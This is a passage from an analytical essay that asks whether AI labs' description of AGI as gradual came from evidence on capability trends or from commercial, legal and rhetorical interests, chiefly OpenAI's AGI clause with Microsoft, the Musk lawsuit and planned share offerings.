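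Epoch's public scores allow a partial check. Anthropic's best model rose from 141.8 in February 2025 to 150.0 that November, or about 11 points a year. By June 2026 it had reached 162.5, a rate of about 23 points a year, so Anthropic's pace did double. But the best score from any company rose at about 14 points a year in the first period and 17 in the second, a much smaller change that could easily be noise. Anthropic started the second period 3 points behind the leader and finished slightly ahead, so some of its acceleration was catching up. *Claude Mythos #3* reports that Naam had made a similar argument about Mythos Preview, and that Greenblatt doubts the comparison means much.

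Anthropic's own figures for Mythos Preview are no more decisive. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the company's results, Anthropic split its trend in two and found that the later slope was between 1.86 and 4.28 times as steep as the earlier one, depending on where it made the split.

OpenAI describes a milder effect. In September it announced in *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its staff were writing code faster and running more experiments, but OpenAI expected overall progress to speed up less, because research has many other bottlenecks.

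Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes three links in the loop through which AI progress could feed on itself: better AI does more research work, more research work adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he did before. He is less sure of the second, because a shortage of computing power for experiments has not stopped a doubling but might stop what comes after it. He therefore thinks it is much more likely that AI will fully automate AI research soon, but only moderately more likely that an intelligence explosion will follow.

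The pace of progress can change without a jump, so a forecaster can defend the continuous view by drawing a new trend line after each change. But this defence becomes less useful each time, because planners want to know what the next system will be like. The slope changed by roughly a factor of two in 2024 and perhaps again, at least at Anthropic, since late 2025.

### Which evidence came first?

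The table sets the main evidence beside the labs' statements.

| Date | Evidence | Statement by a lab |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws | |
| April 2020 | AI Impacts' count of past jumps | |
| 2022 | Ganguli and colleagues, then Wei and colleagues, on sudden abilities | |
| January–February 2023 | | Altman and OpenAI describe AGI as gradual |
| March 2023 | OpenAI's report on GPT-4 | Anthropic's *Core views* |
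| April 2023 | Schaeffer and colleagues' reply on scoring | |
| November 2023 | | Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" |
| Early March 2025 | | OpenAI's safety essay |
| 19 March 2025 | METR's first time horizons | |
| April 2025 | | Google DeepMind's continuity assumption |
| April 2026 | Epoch AI's report on the bend in its index | |

When OpenAI began describing AGI as gradual, the published evidence was mixed. The scaling laws, then three years old, supported the gradual view, but the latest research on abilities was evidence against it, and the Stanford reply had not yet appeared. OpenAI had better evidence in private. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* reports that OpenAI predicted the model's loss using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. OpenAI also used models trained with at most a thousandth to predict how many of a set of programming problems GPT-4 would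 solve. GPT-4 was finished about six months before the report came out, so OpenAI's leaders probably knew these results when they wrote *Planning for AGI and beyond*. They did not mention the results there and instead cited the unexpected success of language models.

Altman did cite scaling laws later, in *Three Observations*, a blog post from February 2025. He wrote that they hold over many orders of magnitude and that spending more money brings continuous and predictable gains. The safety essay came out a month later and cited no measurements for its claim that progress is continuous. OpenAI had released o1 three months before the essay, and Epoch's figures now place that model 16 months ahead of the old trend. This is the clearest break in the index, although nobody had yet measured it when OpenAI described progress as continuous.

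Anthropic's language best fitted the evidence available at the time. *Core views* drew on both the scaling laws and Anthropic researchers' work on abilities that appear suddenly, and progress since then looks much like what it predicted.

Of the three companies, Google DeepMind examined the question most thoroughly. Its 2025 paper cited evidence for continuity and discussed the weaknesses of that evidence. But Morris and colleagues had already argued in 2023 that AGI comes in levels, and their argument did not depend on evidence about the pace of progress.

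## Did commercial, legal or rhetorical interests drive the change?

OpenAI's published reasons for describing AGI as gradual were weaker than the evidence it held in private, so something other than evidence may have shaped its language. Money is the obvious candidate, because for nearly seven years OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft contained an AGI clause, which tied Microsoft's rights or payments to whether OpenAI had reached AGI.

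If OpenAI gained from describing AGI as a gradual process, its leaders may still have believed that description, and it may still be true. Even if they were sincere, that wouldn't show that progress is gradual.

### The AGI clause

Under the AGI clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse if OpenAI built AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause from the 2019 announcement that OpenAI would license "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft until the clause ended. The clause let a nonprofit that had promised AGI to everyone raise money without selling AGI itself. According to Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, it was probably an easy concession at the time.

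The only public definition was in OpenAI's Charter, and its vagueness favoured OpenAI, which got to interpret it. Reuters compares the clause to early catastrophe bonds, which pass the risk of hurricanes and floods from insurers to investors. After a 2008 hurricane, a reinsurer and its bondholders fought for five years over what one such bond covered. Catastrophe bonds have since moved towards triggers that anyone can check, such as the wind speed at a particular place, but the Charter's standard of "most economically valuable work" is much harder to check.

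By early 2023 Microsoft had invested about $13 billion and had much more to lose from a vague definition of AGI. According to a report in The Information that Willison quotes, that year's agreement added a condition that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* adds that the systems also had to outperform people at most commercially valuable work. Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target of $92 billion, about seven times its investment, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). The profit test looks more like a way to make sure that investors got paid before their rights lapsed than a theory of intelligence.

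The dollar figure was much more precise than the Charter's wording, and it favoured Microsoft. When The Information described the test in December 2024, OpenAI did not expect an annual profit until 2029. If it then earned $20 billion a year, its total profits would reach $100 billion at the end of 2033. OpenAI could perhaps have claimed success earlier, because the reported test required only the ability to generate the profits.

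Microsoft was still uneasy. It had access to OpenAI's technology through 2030, and the only risk was that OpenAI's board might decide its AI could outsmart people (Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati, *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation*). Microsoft reportedly feared that OpenAI would declare AGI too early, based on one impressive model (Nolan, 2025, *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*). The companies never published the contract, so it isn't clear how the board's power fitted with the profit test. By August 2025, Microsoft was reportedly pushing to remove the clause and had considered walking away from the deal (Goldman, 2025, *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*).

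That year Wired also reported on a debate inside OpenAI about "Five Levels", an unpublished paper on measuring AI progress. According to Goldman's summary, the debate was about whether publishing the paper could make it harder for OpenAI to declare that it had achieved AGI. For example, if OpenAI had published a scale in the spring that put its best model at the second of five levels, Microsoft could have cited the scale to dispute a declaration of AGI in the autumn.

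This debate is the most direct evidence that the clause affected what OpenAI was willing to publish about AGI. But the clause gave OpenAI a reason not to discuss grades of progress, which suggests that it was not the source of the company's gradual language.

### The panel, and the end of the clause

In October 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to turn its business into a company that could issue ordinary shares, and it gave up its sole power to declare AGI. An independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration (OpenAI, 2025). Nolan called the panel a win for Microsoft, which also gained rights to models built after AGI. Microsoft could now pursue AGI by itself too, but its computing power would be limited if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI declared AGI. In *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin*, The Decoder complained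 that the companies had not published a definition, any criteria or the panel members' names.

A lot of money still depended on the panel. OpenAI was sending Microsoft about 20 per cent of its revenue, according to Reuters, and those payments would essentially stop at AGI. OpenAI therefore gained from a definition that was easy to meet, and Microsoft from a demanding one. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had already said that the real test was the world economy growing at 10 per cent a year, and that for a company to award itself an AGI milestone was "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

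In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement, published by Microsoft, that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed. Two months later they announced new terms.

| Term | October 2025 | 27 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights | Until AGI | None |
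| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, at the same percentage, with a cap on the total |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | 20 per cent of its revenue from selling OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud | None |

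OpenAI (2026) described its remaining payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Both Willison and Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, take this to mean that the clause is no longer in effect.

The reported cause of the new deal had little to do with AGI. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, OpenAI planned to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, and Microsoft worried that this might breach their contract. The new terms let OpenAI use any cloud and limited what it would pay. They also gave Microsoft predictability, which it had reason to want, since Foley notes that OpenAI accounted for 45 per cent of its $625 billion backlog of cloud orders. Once the payments were governed by a date and a cap, neither company could gain under this contract from a precise or a vague definition of AGI.

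### Which way did the clause push OpenAI?

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft gave it a reason to keep AGI a distinct event, contrary to the simplest commercial explanation, which is that OpenAI blurred AGI because of the contract. The contract's AGI clause was worth something to OpenAI only if the company could one day announce that AGI had arrived and be believed. Yet OpenAI published its safety essay in March 2025, while the clause was in force, and Microsoft could have quoted it against any such announcement. A two-year difference in when AGI was declared could have been worth billions of dollars to OpenAI, but in June 2025 Altman told a business audience that whether one declares AGI "victory in 2026 or 2028" mattered far less than a "shockingly smooth exponential" (AI Magazine, 2025).

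Still, these statements hurt OpenAI less than they might seem to, because it could still have picked a point on the continuum and called it AGI. Until October 2025, OpenAI seems to have had the right to decide when a vague concept applied, which is a strong position in a negotiation. The Decoder said that tying so much money to a single declaration contradicted OpenAI's gradual view. That is a fair criticism of how the companies talked, but a contract has to name a date or event even when the change it concerns is gradual.

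The timing is also evidence against the simplest explanation, that the AGI clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft drove the change. OpenAI was describing AGI as gradual by early 2023, when Microsoft was making its largest early investment, and continued to after April 2026, when the clause no longer gave it an incentive. In September, when the Stratechery interviewer remarked that AGI was finally out of the Microsoft agreement, Brockman still answered that no agreed moment had come. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also describe AGI as gradual, and neither is known to have had such a clause.

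The clause may have had the narrower effect of making OpenAI's leaders careful about announcing that AGI had arrived. Brockman was free to say in September 2026 that he thought it had, because nothing in the Microsoft contract depended on it any more. But according to Reuters, Altman had said "we built AGI" on a podcast in late 2025, while the panel was still in place. A casual remark may have seemed harmless by then, since only the panel's agreement would have had any effect.

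### A reason to keep releasing models

OpenAI had a much more direct interest in the idea that releasing models makes AI safer. Altman was making this argument within two months of ChatGPT's launch, when it gave the company a safety reason to sell a popular new product. The timing therefore fits a commercial explanation well.

Anthropic and Google also sell a series of improving models, so all three companies have a similar interest in saying that AGI will arrive through such a series. All three labs believe in gradual progress, but OpenAI has argued most strongly that deployment helps safety, a conclusion that matched its new business. Anthropic and Google DeepMind's researchers have been more cautious about release. People with no models to sell, including Narayanan, Kapoor and Mowshowitz, also think that AGI has no sharp boundary, though Mowshowitz rejects many of the conclusions OpenAI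 draws from this.

Investors give AI companies another reason to play down the idea of AGI as an endpoint. In 2019 OpenAI was licensing "pre-AGI" technology, an arrangement that would in effect expire when AGI arrived. That mattered little while AGI seemed remote. Reuters reported that in February 2026 Altman told CNBC that AGI was now a "near-term thing" and that OpenAI was therefore no longer making deals that end when it arrives. A company that hopes to sell its services for decades needs partners to believe that business will continue after AGI. This interest grows stronger the sooner its leaders expect AGI, so it is compatible with their sincerity.

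OpenAI denies that its language is just marketing. The Stratechery interviewer noticed that OpenAI described its new model Astra as a practical tool, unlike its competitors' announcements, and asked whether this was a marketing decision. Brockman answered that it reflected "a deep fundamental value". He said that people matter because they are human, not only because they can do tasks, and that human oversight has to last forever. He added that staff spend a lot of time thinking about how to present their work. Both parts of the answer are believable. OpenAI presumably chose its gradual language deliberately too, but that doesn't show the company was insincere.

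### Was OpenAI trying to avoid regulation?

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, thinks such interests did drive the change. After Altman said in the summer of 2025 that AGI was not a very useful term, Tegmark told Goldman that it was smarter for companies "to just talk about AGI in private with their investors". He compared playing down the term to a cocaine salesman saying it is unclear whether cocaine is really a drug.

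Some of the evidence supports him. The $100 billion definition comes from documents that OpenAI gave to investors and never published. In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, with $35 billion of that conditional. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report that the condition would be either an AGI milestone or a share offering. According to GeekWire, Amazon's filing leaves the milestone blank, so the link to AGI remains speculation.

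OpenAI also became less forthcoming about danger. In 2023 it promised to operate as if the risks were existential. *Sam Altman Wrote OpenAI's Principles. The Timing Is Hard to Ignore* (Harvey, 2026) recounts that in April 2026, reporters from The New Yorker asked to speak to anyone at OpenAI who worked on existential safety, and a spokesperson said he was not familiar with the term.

However, OpenAI never stopped talking about AGI in public. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) reports that Altman was saying AGI was "coming into view" in the same month as the safety essay, and that many researchers dismissed such claims as marketing. A few weeks later, OpenAI (2025) told a federal court that its "one mission" since its founding had been to ensure that AGI benefits all humanity. These statements would have undermined any attempt to make regulators forget about AGI.

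Calls for limits are a better test, because a company that only wanted to escape regulation would be unlikely to ask for more. Democracy Now! reported that in July 2026 more than 1,100 scientists and senior employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to back international efforts to "deliberately pace" the most advanced AI. Altman's December call for government limits on models' intelligence also suggests that escaping regulation was not the only motive.

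These statements go only partly against the speakers' financial interests. A rule that binds every lab sets back a leading lab much less than pausing alone would, and smaller rivals may find it harder to meet. Saying that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises it. Anthropic's six-week training delay is stronger evidence, since no law required it and no rival had to match it, though six weeks is not long. None of this shows what Altman wanted in the summer of 2025, more than a year earlier, so Tegmark's charge could be right about that summer even if it is wrong about the following year.

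His charge is also about the term AGI, which a lab could drop while still expecting a sudden jump. Executives at Anthropic and Google DeepMind were still calling themselves "AGI-pilled" that August, according to Goldman, although both labs describe progress as gradual.

Altman's own explanation is that people define AGI differently, and that "the same person often will define it differently", as AI Magazine reports. That is true, and Altman himself has defined AGI in different ways.

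### A test OpenAI might have failed

A company that expects to miss a target has a reason to say that the target doesn't matter. In late 2024 Altman said that OpenAI might achieve AGI in 2025. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and disappointed many people who had expected a breakthrough. The same summer, Altman said that AGI was not a useful term. Later a team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety scored GPT-5 at 57 per cent across ten areas of cognition, well below the standard of a well-educated adult, according to Fortune (2026).

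This can explain why Altman repeated the point in August 2025, but not why he first made it. In June 2025, two months before GPT-5's release, he said that the question of what AGI is mostly "doesn't matter". He had already called AGI blurry in January 2023, when ChatGPT was doing far better than anyone at OpenAI had expected.

Altman and Brockman started using the word "AGI" again in August and September 2026, once the models were much stronger, as one would expect if the company had avoided tests until it could pass them. But the AGI clause and a large lawsuit were also gone by then, so we can't tell from the timing whether they had avoided the word because of weaker models, the clause or the lawsuit. Altman had also said "we built AGI" in late 2025, which doesn't fit a pattern of avoiding the word until the models were stronger.

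OpenAI has also set itself a different target. In autumn 2025 Altman and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, said they wanted a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and would "define what that means" rather than try to "satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI". The Decoder objects that this lets Altman pick whatever performance goal he likes. The goal is loose, but it has a deadline. If OpenAI's staff are still choosing and running most of its experiments in spring 2028, Altman and Pachocki will find it hard to argue that they succeeded.

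### The Musk trial and the share offerings

Musk's lawsuit gave OpenAI legal reasons to be careful about what it said. He argued that Altman and Brockman had deceived him when he made the donations that established OpenAI. He wanted up to $134 billion in damages, the removal of both men and the reversal of OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. Altman published "Our principles", which says little about AGI, just before the trial opened.

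The date OpenAI published the principles is poor evidence for any one motive, even if it looks suspicious, because a lot else was happening that weekend. The day before, Altman had apologised to the community of Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned a ChatGPT user months before he carried out a mass shooting there, but had not told the police. The day after publication, OpenAI and Microsoft announced the end of the AGI clause. Harvey connects the timing of the principles to the shooting and other bad press. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* describes them as a defence of business decisions, including enormous purchases of computing power that Altman admits look "weird".

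The lawsuit would also be a strange reason for OpenAI to play down AGI. OpenAI answered Musk that it had kept to its mission, which is about AGI, so its court filing mentioned AGI in the first paragraph. The gradual view was more than a year old when the lawsuit began in 2024, and it persisted after a jury rejected the case in May 2026, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

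Share offerings don't explain the change any better, because they can push a company's language in almost any direction. In February 2026, OpenAI was aiming to go public in the last quarter of the year, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon’s $50 Billion OpenAI Investment Could Hinge on AGI*. Shay Boloor, a market strategist, told Goldman that less talk of AGI was "very healthy", because markets reward execution over vague promises. Yet the promise of AGI had helped OpenAI raise billions, and if the report about Amazon was right, reaching it might bring in $35 billion more. Companies that sell shares also have to warn investors about serious risks, and Anthropic's warning about automated AI research drew attention to a threshold instead of blurring it.

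### How the explanations compare

The table sets out what each explanation would lead one to expect.

| Explanation | What one would expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence | Language changes after new results, and labs cite them | OpenAI cited the success of language models in 2023 but no measurements in its 2025 essay |
| The AGI clause | OpenAI keeps AGI easy to declare, and its language changes with the contract | OpenAI played AGI down while the clause stood and kept its gradual view afterwards |
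| Sales of successive models | Gradual language arrives with the products and supports releasing them | Altman made the argument within two months of ChatGPT's launch, but rival sellers were more cautious about release |
| Reassuring the public and regulators | Labs talk less about AGI and danger, and oppose limits | This partly fits 2025 but not late 2026, when Altman and Amodei asked for limits |
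| A concept that stopped being useful | People replace AGI with something they can measure, even where money is at stake | A date and a cap replaced AGI in the Microsoft contract, but OpenAI still uses the word in promotion |

Evidence best explains why the labs came to believe that AGI is a gradual process. All of them could see the success of language models, which OpenAI gave as a reason at the time, and critics with no commercial interest came to a similar view of AGI. OpenAI's interest in selling models better explains the claims it based on that belief, especially the claim that deployment aids safety.

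The idea that AGI had stopped being a useful concept fits the contract best. Microsoft and OpenAI wanted opposite things from the definition, and they eventually agreed to do without one. The concept no longer helped them decide who owed whom money, but it remained useful for recruiting, raising capital and announcing new models. OpenAI's leaders still use the term where nobody can hold them to a definition, which is the strongest evidence that rhetoric plays some part.

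Evidence of insincerity is harder to find. The clearest would be a private message in which an OpenAI leader predicted that AGI would arrive suddenly while the company was publicly saying it would come gradually. The founders' early emails roughly agree with the Charter, since both treat AGI as a recognisable moment. There is a more general reason for doubt about later years. According to Harvey, the New Yorker reported that Sutskever had compiled 70 pages of Slack messages alleging that Altman misled OpenAI's board about safety protocols. If the allegation is true, people should trust Altman's assurances less, but it has no bearing on how he expects AGI to arrive. He has said much the same thing about that since January 2023, while OpenAI's contracts, products and legal position have changed.

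OpenAI could sincerely believe that releasing each model makes the next one safer and still be wrong. Its business depends on that claim, and it has offered less evidence for it than for the claim that progress is gradual.
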